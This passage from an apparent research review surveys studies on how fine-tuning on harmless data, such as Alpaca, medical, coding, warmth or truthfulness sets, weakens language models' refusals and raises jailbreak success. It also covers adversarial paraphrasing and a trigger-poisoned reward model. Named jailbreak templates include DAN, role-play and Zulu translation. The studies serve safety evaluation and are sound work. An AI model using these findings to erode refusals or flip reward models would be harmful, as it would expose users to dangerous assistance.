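With standard training, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more on safety than on ordinary chat, where it fell by 5.0 points. The penalty made the model more consistent but lowered accuracy on the original safety pairs by 5.7 points, compared with 1.7 to 4.2 points in the benchmark's other sections. So an objective with no connection to safety made a reward model worse at judging safety. Wu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, and suggest this is why the penalty didn't help with altered safety prompts as it did elsewhere.

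Every version started from the same language model rather than from a finished reward model, so this still isn't further fine-tuning. RewardBench's safety section also mixes harmful requests with harmless ones, so the loss in score could come from preferring harmful answers, needless refusals, or both.

The reward model given standard training on HelpSteer2 got 84.6% of safety pairs right, even though HelpSteer2 doesn't explicitly cover safety. In contrast, reward models trained only on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF ranked almost every refusal below the harmful answer. One possible reason is that the HelpSteer2 model began as a language model that had already learned to follow instructions, while the small models in the HH-RLHF experiments began as base models. Another is that HelpSteer2's raters weren't choosing between answers to people who were trying to get help with something. Either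 way, general training on answer quality doesn't always teach a reward model to give refusals low scores.

Tests that use random rewording probably understate what an attacker could achieve. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for the most damaging rewordings. The researchers started with harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF that each reward model ranked correctly. For up to 15 rounds, they found the words that most affected the scores and had GPT-4o replace them with equivalents, stopping once the ranking flipped. In a separate test, they added short remarks to the answers, praising the worse one and criticising the better one.

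| Reward model | Correct before any change | Of these, flipped by paraphrasing | Of these, flipped by added remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

A fourth model had been poisoned during training so that a trigger in the prompt would reverse its preferences. The trigger flipped the model's ranking on 92.5% of the pairs the model had ranked correctly.

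The flip rates are worst cases, so they aren't comparable with SEAL's drop of three points from ordinary rewriting. The HH-RLHF pairs are also hard to rank. The larger Skywork model ranks only 61.9% of them correctly, but it scores 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench 2. Many HH-RLHF pairs contain two similar answers, one slightly less harmful than the other, while RewardBench 2 compares a refusal with answers that comply. Margins on the HH-RLHF pairs are probably small, and the search might flip far fewer pairs in which one answer is clearly less harmful.

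The paper describes Beaver-7B as safety-trained and concludes that safety training alone doesn't remove the instability. Beaver-7B is a poor test of that claim because it is the reward model from a project that trains a separate cost model to judge harm. Its accuracy on the original pairs was also barely better than guessing.

The researchers also tried to repair the models without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They then suppressed the 200 features that rose most when the text was altered. In the larger Skywork model, this restored the correct ranking for 29.5% of the flipped paraphrases. It had a side effect on RewardBench 2 that bears on whether instruction-following and safety depend on the same parts of a reward model:

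| RewardBench 2 section | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen3 4B, before | Qwen3 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction-following | 61.2% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 29.4% |
| Staying on topic | 98.0% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 59.4% |
| Safety | 95.1% | 95.8% | 92.0% | 93.1% |

Judgements of instruction-following got much worse, but the safety scores hardly changed. The two may rely on different features, in which case training one wouldn't necessarily disturb the other. But this safety section can't detect over-refusal, so a damaged model that defaulted to preferring refusals would look unharmed. Running the repaired models on harmless requests would show which explanation is right.

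### From a benchmark score to a trained policy

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model's errors can greatly change the jailbreak rate even when the policy stays the same. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer to a jailbreak 5% of the time, and the answers are independent. If the reward model always scores harmful answers above refusals, sampling five answers raises the rate to $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, and sampling 64 raises it to 96%. If it always scores refusals higher, the rate drops almost to zero in both cases.

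Some benchmarks predict fairly well how reward models perform when choosing among several answers. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five answers and tested the chosen ones on other benchmarks, including AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Models that ranked higher on RMB tended to choose better answers, while rankings on the original RewardBench predicted this poorly. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated closely with best-of-N results.

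Benchmark scores are less closely linked to policy performance when the reward model is used to train the policy. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the benchmark score mattered less than whether the reward model matched the policy.

A reward model with lower benchmark scores can still lead to better answers. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for consistency, and it did worse than the standard one in every section of RewardBench. They used each model to choose the best of 64 answers, and also to fine-tune a policy on the chosen answers. A language-model judge preferred the results from the more consistent reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The prompts were mostly general, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks.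 The consistent model's largest drop in accuracy was on safety, which a developer who looked only at the overall quality of the answers would have had no reason to notice.

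## Experiments on models fine-tuned with harmless data

Researchers have tested policies more directly than reward models. In the basic experiment, they take a finished policy that refuses harmful requests, train it on harmless data, and then test its refusals again. Most of these experiments test with plain harmful requests. The one that reports results for both plain requests and jailbreak prompts found that jailbreak prompts can reveal damage that plain requests miss.

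### General instructions

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions with answers, for one epoch (one pass through the data). They then sent each model 330 plain harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the shares that got a 5:

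| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The same model has two starting rates because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The researchers kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training. For Llama on Alpaca, harmful answers rose from 1 to 53. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so chance variation between attempts can't explain an increase this large.

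The training settings affected the result. Meta's recommended recipe for Llama used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.00002 and a batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment) of 128. Qi and colleagues also tried a learning rate of 0.00005 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, which they attribute to larger and less stable updates. But a batch size of 16 means eight times as many updates per epoch as 128, so some of the effect may come from more training.

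Training on Alpaca for more epochs did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting made the models worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones. If so, a harmfulness rate that levels off late in training doesn't mean the models have regained their earlier tendency to refuse.

Both models were also more vulnerable to requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than to those in other categories, whichever harmless dataset they were fine-tuned on. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training, or the text the models first learned from, covered some categories better than others. Another possible explanation is that requests for campaign material or misleading emails resemble the writing tasks in Alpaca.

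Newer models have given less harmful answers after training on Alpaca. As a baseline for the work on overriding refusals described in the theory section, Wang and colleagues trained two Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model on it. The average harmfulness of the models' answers to AdvBench requests was then between 1.00 and 1.13 on a five-point scale. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment, Llama-2's average rose from 1.05 to 1.79 on a similar scale, but with different requests. However, Wang and colleagues used only 1,000 examples and trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while Qi and colleagues updated all of Llama-2's weights, so the lower scores could be due to the gentler training rather than better models.

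### Medical, coding and science data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tested fine-tuned policies with jailbreaks as well as plain requests. They trained Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 with LoRA on four harmless datasets, which covered medicine, Python coding, science and technology, and Singapore's culture. Each model then answered 5,000 plain and 5,000 attack-enhanced questions from SALAD-Bench, and the benchmark's own judge decided which answers were unsafe. These are the attack success rates:

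| Training data | Llama-3, plain | Llama-3, attacked | Mistral, plain | Mistral, attacked | Qwen2, plain | Qwen2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 86.5% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 95.8% | 41.2% | 98.0% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| Coding | 4.3% | 73.4% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 3.2% | 90.8% |
| Science | 3.7% | 57.3% | 46.7% | 98.2% | 5.6% | 87.8% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 29.0% | 21.7% | 92.8% | 4.4% | 79.3% |

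Testing only plain questions would have missed that fine-tuning on coding or science data weakened Llama-3's refusals. On attack-enhanced questions, the rate of harmful answers doubled after coding data and rose by 21 points after science data.

Mistral shows the reverse pattern, probably because it already failed 94% of the attack-enhanced questions before any training. Further damage could show up only on the plain questions, where its failure rate rose by 6 to 31 points. Qwen2 also had little room to get worse, which is likely when questions are chosen because they draw unsafe answers. The large jailbreak effect therefore comes from Llama-3 alone, and the results for the other two models neither confirm nor contradict it.

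The researchers kept only the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, so the results don't show when Llama-3's jailbreak rate rose. Some runs may also have trained for longer than others, which could explain some of the difference between datasets. The main results don't include over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), so the drop to 29.0% after the Singapore data could reflect better judgement or just more refusal.

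### Answer format, identity statements and role-play

Li and colleagues wanted to know why the Singapore data was different. They noticed that its answers were neatly laid out in Markdown with itemised lists. To test whether this mattered, they had another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite the answers in the other three datasets in the same style without changing their meaning. They then repeated the training. These are the rates on attack-enhanced questions:

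| Training data | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, reformatted | Mistral, original | Mistral, reformatted | Qwen2, original | Qwen2, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 95.8% | 70.3% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Coding | 73.4% | 36.7% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 90.8% | 83.7% |
| Science | 57.3% | 32.2% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 64.8% |

The rate fell in all nine comparisons, and for Llama-3 on coding data it returned to its starting level. Li and colleagues conclude that models have a preferred answer format, probably from their earlier training, and that fine-tuning on answers in that format protects refusal.

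Wording may be part of the cause, along with layout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is safety-trained and closely related to Llama-3, so when it rewrote the answers, it also put them in wording that such a model would choose. Training on familiar wording should change a model less, whatever the layout. Li and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend synthetic data from well-aligned models. A useful control would have the same model paraphrase the answers without changing their layout.

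If format were the main factor, stripping the structure from the Singapore answers should have done harm. It hardly did, so the researchers looked for something else. GPT-4 had written those answers without access to the web, and thousands of them included a phrase such as "as an AI", often to warn that the information might be out of date. Removing these statements had a dramatic effect on Llama-3:

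| Version of the Singapore data | Plain | Attack-enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Structure removed | 3.1% | 33.5% |
| Structure and AI statements removed | 39.3% | 90.4% |
| Same, with the model told to act as a tourist guide | 64.2% | 96.4% |

Every version of the dataset consists of harmless answers about Singapore. Yet once the AI statements were removed, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 39% of plain harmful questions, a higher rate than after fine-tuning on the medical data. The rate rose less for the other two models, from 24.0% to 38.0% for Mistral and from 4.3% to 5.8% for Qwen2.

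Li and colleagues call this "identity calibration". On their account, the statements remind the model during training that it is a language model, and its safety behaviour is tied to that identity. A simpler explanation is that the statements work as mild refusals. An answer that begins by stating what an AI can't know resembles the opening of a refusal, and Li and colleagues themselves count refusals as a typical example of identity calibration. Training on thousands of such answers would keep the model producing refusal-like openings, which could help preserve refusal if it depends on the first few tokens. Researchers could test the two explanations by training a model on answers that mention being an AI but state no limitation.

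Li and colleagues removed the AI statements, which were easier to find there, only from the version without structure. The experiment had no version that kept the original layout but removed the AI statements, so the results can't show whether good formatting alone would have protected the model.

Role-play is the third factor. The prompts in the medical dataset tell the model to act as a medical professional. Removing that instruction lowered Llama-3's attack-enhanced rate from 95.8% to 77.3% with the original answers, and from 70.3% to 45.7% with the reformatted ones. Reformatting the answers and removing the role together eliminated about 85% of the increase caused by the medical data, without changing the medical content. This is good evidence that the subject of the data wasn't the main problem, at least for Llama-3.

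Removing the role changed the attack-enhanced rates of Mistral and Qwen2 by less than two points, and adding a role to the Singapore data sometimes lowered them. The role-play result is therefore specific to Llama-3, but it has the clearest link in the study to instruction-following. A role is an instruction, and in many jailbreaks the attacker asks the model to play a character who would comply. Training a model to adopt roles could make those jailbreaks more effective, as the theory of competing objectives would predict. Breaking the results down by type of jailbreak would show whether the success rate of role-play attacks rose the most.

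### How reward models scored the same data

In the second half of the study, Li and colleagues tested whether reward models could have predicted any of these results. They scored the medical examples with each of five released reward models, then fine-tuned Llama-3 separately on the 4,000 highest-scoring and the 4,000 lowest-scoring examples.

With every reward model, training on the highest-scoring examples left Llama-3 safer than training on the lowest-scoring ones, so the scores contain some information about the side effects of harmless data. But the size of the benefit varied, and the reward models often gave their top scores to different examples. The two with the least overlap differed on 2,969 top-scoring examples.

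Next, the researchers compared each original answer with its reformatted version. This is how often the reformatted one scored higher:

| Reward model | Medicine | Coding | Science | Singapore culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Gemma) | 40.5% | 18.8% | 47.8% | 30.5% |
| Skywork (Llama) | 37.4% | 39.1% | 58.6% | 18.5% |
| URM | 14.0% | 8.4% | 36.4% | 27.9% |
| QRM | 22.3% | 11.9% | 53.7% | 23.7% |
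| InternLM2 | 92.5% | 96.6% | 48.8% | 1.9% |

Li and colleagues argue that a reliable reward model should favour the reformatted medical, coding and science answers, because training on them was safer. Most of the reward models didn't, so Li and colleagues call them unreliable in the paper's title. InternLM2 came closest to the expected pattern, even though it had the lowest RewardBench score of the five. Li and colleagues suspect the others are overfitted to RewardBench, but leave that question for future work.

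The scores are not enough to support this conclusion, because standard training does not teach a reward model to predict whether a policy trained on an answer will later resist a jailbreak.

The rewritten answers may also have scored low because rewriting made many of them slightly worse. Rewriting added structure to the medical, coding and science answers but removed it from the Singapore ones. InternLM2 scored the more structured version higher in medicine, coding and Singapore culture. With two exceptions in science, the other four models usually scored the rewritten answer lower whether it had gained or lost structure, which would make sense if rewriting had made many answers worse. Human ratings of both versions would show whether it did.

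A developer can't rely on a reward model to pick which of two versions of a harmless answer is safer to train on. But the experiment doesn't measure whether reward models misrank harmful answers above refusals, because no pair contains both. It also used the reward models without further training.

### Training a policy to refuse less

Developers often fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmless requests. This directly opposes a behaviour that safety training put in place, so it's a likely source of damage. The effect that Wang and colleagues found was large on all three of their models. These are the average harmfulness scores on AdvBench after training, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful assistance:

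| Model | Trained on ordinary requests | Trained on requests it tended to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 |

Results on two other collections of harmful requests were in the same direction. A content filter flagged none of the training examples as harmful, so a developer who screened the data would have found nothing wrong.

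Wang and colleagues isolated the cause better in a smaller experiment, using four training sets with the same 100 answers but differently worded requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After fine-tuning, its harmfulness scores on requests it had never seen were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, in the same order. The more of the training requests the model would originally have refused, the more harmful its answers became. The researchers ran each condition only once, but an increase at every step is hard to attribute to chance alone.

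Counting refusal phrases would again have overstated the damage. In one run, 94% of answers contained no refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness was only 2.47.

Wang and colleagues checked that the trained model still behaved normally on 200 ordinary instructions. It refused 3.5% of them, compared with 3.0% before training. But such prompts don't tend to provoke needless refusals, so the check can't show whether training reduced over-refusal in general. Without results on a test set like XSTest, we don't know how much a developer would gain in exchange for the weaker refusals.

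This mechanism doesn't easily explain what coding data did to Llama-3 in the earlier study. A model rarely refuses to write a Python function, so there would have been few refusals to override. Fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca data seemed to do little harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but so did fine-tuning on coding data when Li and colleagues tested it with plain questions. Wang and colleagues' requests were not designed to defeat refusal either, so their baseline could have similar damage that the test missed.

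### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound warmer is a purer test of a change in style, because the facts in its answers are supposed to stay the same. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound like a close, supportive friend. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o itself, two Llama models, a Mistral model and a Qwen model.

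The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 points on average, and the gap grew to 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. In a control experiment, training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style caused little or no increase in errors, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the rise.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that the warm models refused AdvBench requests about as often as the originals. AdvBench consists of plain requests, to which attackers normally add a jailbreak. The paper describes no such step, although it calls AdvBench an adversarial-attacks benchmark. The result therefore shows that warmth training left ordinary refusal intact, but not whether it made the models easier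 to jailbreak.

The training data may also have helped the models keep refusing harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations into six types, one of which was refusals, and sampled equally from each. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", so some were probably not refusals of anything harmful. Still, about a sixth of the sample contained such phrases, and GPT-4o was told to keep the content of the replies when making them warmer, so the models were trained on warm refusals. A developer who trains a companion app on friendly chat alone might get a different result.

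Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training does make models more susceptible to jailbreaks. They ask whether warmth itself or the way developers build the training data causes this, and they test data that pairs disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. Their finding may not contradict the AdvBench result. After training on coding data, Llama-3's susceptibility did not change on plain questions but rose sharply on attack-enhanced ones. The two warmth studies also used different training data, so either the type of question or the training data could explain the disagreement.

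Ibrahim and colleagues could settle this without new training. They saved eight checkpoints of each of the four open models, between half an epoch and ten epochs, and measured the warmth of each checkpoint. Running jailbreak prompts on those checkpoints would show whether the jailbreak rate rises with warmth.

### Training for truthfulness

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested whether making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful also makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. The two could be linked because a truthful model should give correct information when it has it, and a refusal withholds information.

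Their main experiment used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. They first trained a small add-on to give false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This gave them a direction in the model's activity associated with falsehood. They then pushed the model the opposite way, with increasing strength:

| Push towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
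|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A small gain in accuracy came with only a small loss of safety, but a gain of about six points came with a steep rise in harmful answers. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also raised attack success rates.

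It's less clear that truthfulness caused the rise. A strong push in almost any direction might disrupt refusal, and the results don't include a push of the same strength in a random direction. A strong push toward falsehood would also have been an informative comparison, but the table of results stops at a strength of 1 in that direction, where attack success hardly changed.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. They found that some of the heads that contribute most to false answers also contribute to refusals, so suppressing false answers would weaken refusals. When they disabled 20 of the shared heads, the attack success rate rose. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal, but the researchers had selected the heads partly for that reason. Evidence that ordinary training for truthfulness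 suppresses the same heads would be more convincing.

The paper also includes a fine-tuning experiment, on a dataset of commonsense questions:

| Training | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 34.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| LoRA | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Harmful answers became more common. Like the results on Alpaca and medical data, this shows that training on harmless data can weaken refusal. It doesn't show that making a model more truthful has this effect, because truthfulness didn't improve. The difference between standard fine-tuning and LoRA suggests that the training method matters too.

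Mahmoud and colleagues describe their results as jailbreak susceptibility, but as with warmth, the requests in both experiments were plain.

### Which behaviours were tested with jailbreaks

Sorting the results by the type of test makes the evidence on jailbreaks look much thinner than the paper titles suggest:

| What the training targeted | Study | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
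| General instructions | Qi and colleagues | More harmful answers | Not tested |
| Medicine, coding, science | Li and colleagues | Depends on the model and data | Large rise on Llama-3, small rises on two models near the ceiling |
| Singapore culture | Li and colleagues | More on Mistral, little change on the others | Slightly to moderately lower |
| Answering requests the model used to refuse | Wang and colleagues | More harmful answers | Not tested |
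| Warmth | Ibrahim and colleagues | Little change | Not tested |
| Warmth | Cheung and Yang | More harmful output, type of request unclear | Higher |
| Truthfulness, by steering | Mahmoud and colleagues | More harmful answers | Not tested |

Among the untested cases, models that give more harmful answers to plain requests after fine-tuning would most likely also give more to jailbreaks, although the change might be small if a model's rate of harmful answers is already near the maximum. Of these results, a jailbreak test could overturn only the AdvBench result for warmth.

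None of these datasets teaches only narrow instruction-following, such as obeying a word limit or a required format. Alpaca and Dolly come closest, but they also teach the model to answer whatever the user asks. Training on exact constraints could weaken safety less, because it changes how the model answers more than whether it answers. It could also weaken safety more, by making jailbreaks that rely on added constraints more effective.

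The results suggest checking a dataset for answers that state a limitation or decline a request. The Singapore data and Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth data both contained many such answers, and both did little harm to refusal on most of the models tested. Fine-tuning on the Singapore data without those statements severely damaged refusal. The same test on the warmth data would mean removing the refusals from the training set, training the five models again, and checking whether their AdvBench results still match those of the original models.

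## How the training method and the amount of training change the result

Fine-tuning the same model on the same harmless examples can produce different jailbreak rates, depending on the training method and how long training lasts. Longer training seems to raise the rate, but the evidence about which method is safest is weaker. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published jailbreak test of models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions.

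### Six training methods

Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose study tracked jailbreak rates as training grew, compared six methods:

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference answers |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Reference answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model |
| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Reference answers and pairs together |
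| Conditional fine-tuning | Reference answers, with a marker for "safe" or "unsafe" before the prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | Reference answers, with an explicit request for bad behaviour added to half of the prompts |

All six used LoRA with the same learning rate and batch size. The tasks were school maths (the GSM8K dataset), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. The five jailbreaks were fixed templates based on a request for a cheerful opening, an instruction to play "DAN" (a character with no restrictions), role-play, a Wikipedia article and a translation into Zulu.

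With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the attack success rate depended mostly on the model and little on the training method. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, it differed more by method. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the rate rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and ended up lowest with ORPO. They found broadly the same pattern in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

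If each training example is 200 tokens long, the smallest budget is about 125 examples, and the methods' results start to differ at about 1,000. Wang and colleagues found almost no harm from ordinary Alpaca data in their baseline, but they used 1,000 examples, so longer training might have given a different result. A developer who tests for jailbreaks only after a short trial run could likewise miss the damage.

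After training on 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. ORPO's slight advantage in safety came with much lower maths accuracy, 60.0% compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

Both accuracies look poor for this model. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 83.6% on GSM8K without further training. The tests may have used different prompts and scoring, but the gap could mean that fine-tuning made the model worse at maths. If so, the experiment shows what happens when training goes badly, and a developer would probably discard these models before jailbreaks became a concern.

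### A conflict between the curves and the averages

The paper's only table of jailbreak results gives the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training. The last column, added for this report, is the mean across the four tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 11.3% |
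| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% | 11.4% |

On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest average (95% confidence interval 7.3% to 9.7%), though it should have the highest if the methods start out level and it rises fastest. KL-regularised training, which the paper describes as protective, has the highest average (9.9% to 13.1%), and the two intervals don't overlap. On the other three tasks, the methods are too close together to rank.

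A method whose rate climbs from 4% to 13% rises faster than one whose rate climbs from 11% to 12%, but it could still have the lower average. In that case, though, the methods would have started at different rates. The choice of jailbreak may also matter, because the graph that shows supervised fine-tuning and DPO as the most vulnerable covers only the DAN jailbreak, while the table averages over five. Readers can't check either explanation precisely because Vennemeyer and colleagues published the curves as graphs without the underlying values.

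The KL result is also odd because the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so KL-regularised training should have been almost the same as supervised fine-tuning. Yet their rates on GSM8K differ by three points, and the paper reports that undesirable personality traits increased with supervised fine-tuning but not with the KL penalty. Perhaps the penalty has a strong effect despite its small weight. Or perhaps two nearly identical training runs can differ by three points by chance, which is more than most of the differences in the table. Repeated runs could show which explanation is right, but the paper mentions none.

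ORPO's apparent advantage is also uncertain. According to the paper, ORPO halts the rise in jailbreaks, but the jailbreak rate with ORPO was 8.7% at 800,000 tokens, above its average of 6.8%. If both figures cover the same jailbreaks, the rate was higher at the end than it had been on average earlier.

The effect of training length has better support than the ranking of methods, because it appeared in several models and fits Qi and colleagues' finding that smaller batches, which mean more updates, generally did more damage. The rates in the table are low compared with the 57% to 96% that Li and colleagues measured on Llama-3 after training on medical, coding or science data. Fixed templates are weak attacks, and with stronger ones the differences between methods might be clearer or the ranking might change.

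### Methods that also changed the data

The paper describes the data as identical for all six methods, but some methods added information about safety. For DPO and ORPO, the rejected answers included unsafe ones. Write $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one, and

$$\Delta = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x).$$

The paper then gives the two losses as

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{supervised}} - \lambda \log \sigma(\Delta),$$

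where $L_{\text{supervised}}$ is the ordinary loss for copying the reference answer, and $\lambda$ was 0.05. Both losses fall when an unsafe answer becomes less likely relative to a safe one. ORPO models therefore received some safety training that the supervised models did not, which could explain their lower jailbreak rate without any advantage in the method itself.

The comparison between ORPO and DPO is fairer, since both had unsafe answers to learn from. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO did better because copying reference answers anchors the model, while DPO only has to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. DPO may also have done worse because of how it was implemented. Standard DPO measures both probabilities relative to the starting model, but the paper's printed formula leaves that model out. If the code did too, nothing in the loss kept these models near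 their starting point, and standard DPO might do less damage.

Inoculation prompting changed the prompts instead, so that half of them asked for a bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy. The aim is for the model to connect that behaviour with the explicit request and avoid it otherwise. But GSM8K's reference answers are correct, so if the researchers kept them, the model learned from those examples to ignore an instruction to misbehave, which is close to what resisting a jailbreak requires. A control run with harmless instructions that the reference answers also ignore could separate this effect from the intended one.

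### Verifiable rewards and supervised training

Cho and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. They collected pairs of models from before and after training, which was mostly on maths, and sent each model 1,418 harmful requests. They used a trained classifier to label the answers as harmful or not.

The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points on average (95% interval: 2.3 to 4.1) after training with verifiable rewards, but rose by 24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) after supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards avoids the usual trade-off between safety and capability. Their theorem on safety drift predicts this result for cases where reward and safety are independent.

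The results for individual models vary widely around the averages. Weighting the paper's rates for five sets of requests by the number of requests in each set gives an overall rate for each model. Averaging the changes below reproduces both headline figures to within rounding.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Verifiable reward, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
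| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Verifiable reward, maths | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Verifiable reward, maths, different algorithm | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, coding | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
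| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The entire decrease comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose rate of harmful answers fell by 20.4 points from 60% before training. The rate rose in the other four runs with verifiable rewards. Without Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average change would be +0.2 points.

That run may not have made the model much safer. On BeaverTails, the largest set of requests, the share of answers the classifier flagged as harmful fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. But the average score from a second judge, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The classifier counts only clear and substantial instances of harm, so the answers may have become vaguer or less complete without becoming refusals.

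The three instruction-tuned models are the most relevant because they had already learned to refuse. Their rates rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. The increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.001, even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples). Training with verifiable rewards still reduced safety, but much less than supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model did.

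The size of that advantage is uncertain because the models didn't learn the same amount. OpenThinker and s1.1 used other training data, and they improved far more at maths:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 13.3% | 9.8% |
| Verifiable reward | 82.2% | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| Supervised (OpenThinker) | 93.2% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
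| Supervised (s1.1) | 91.6% | 53.3% | 44.1% |

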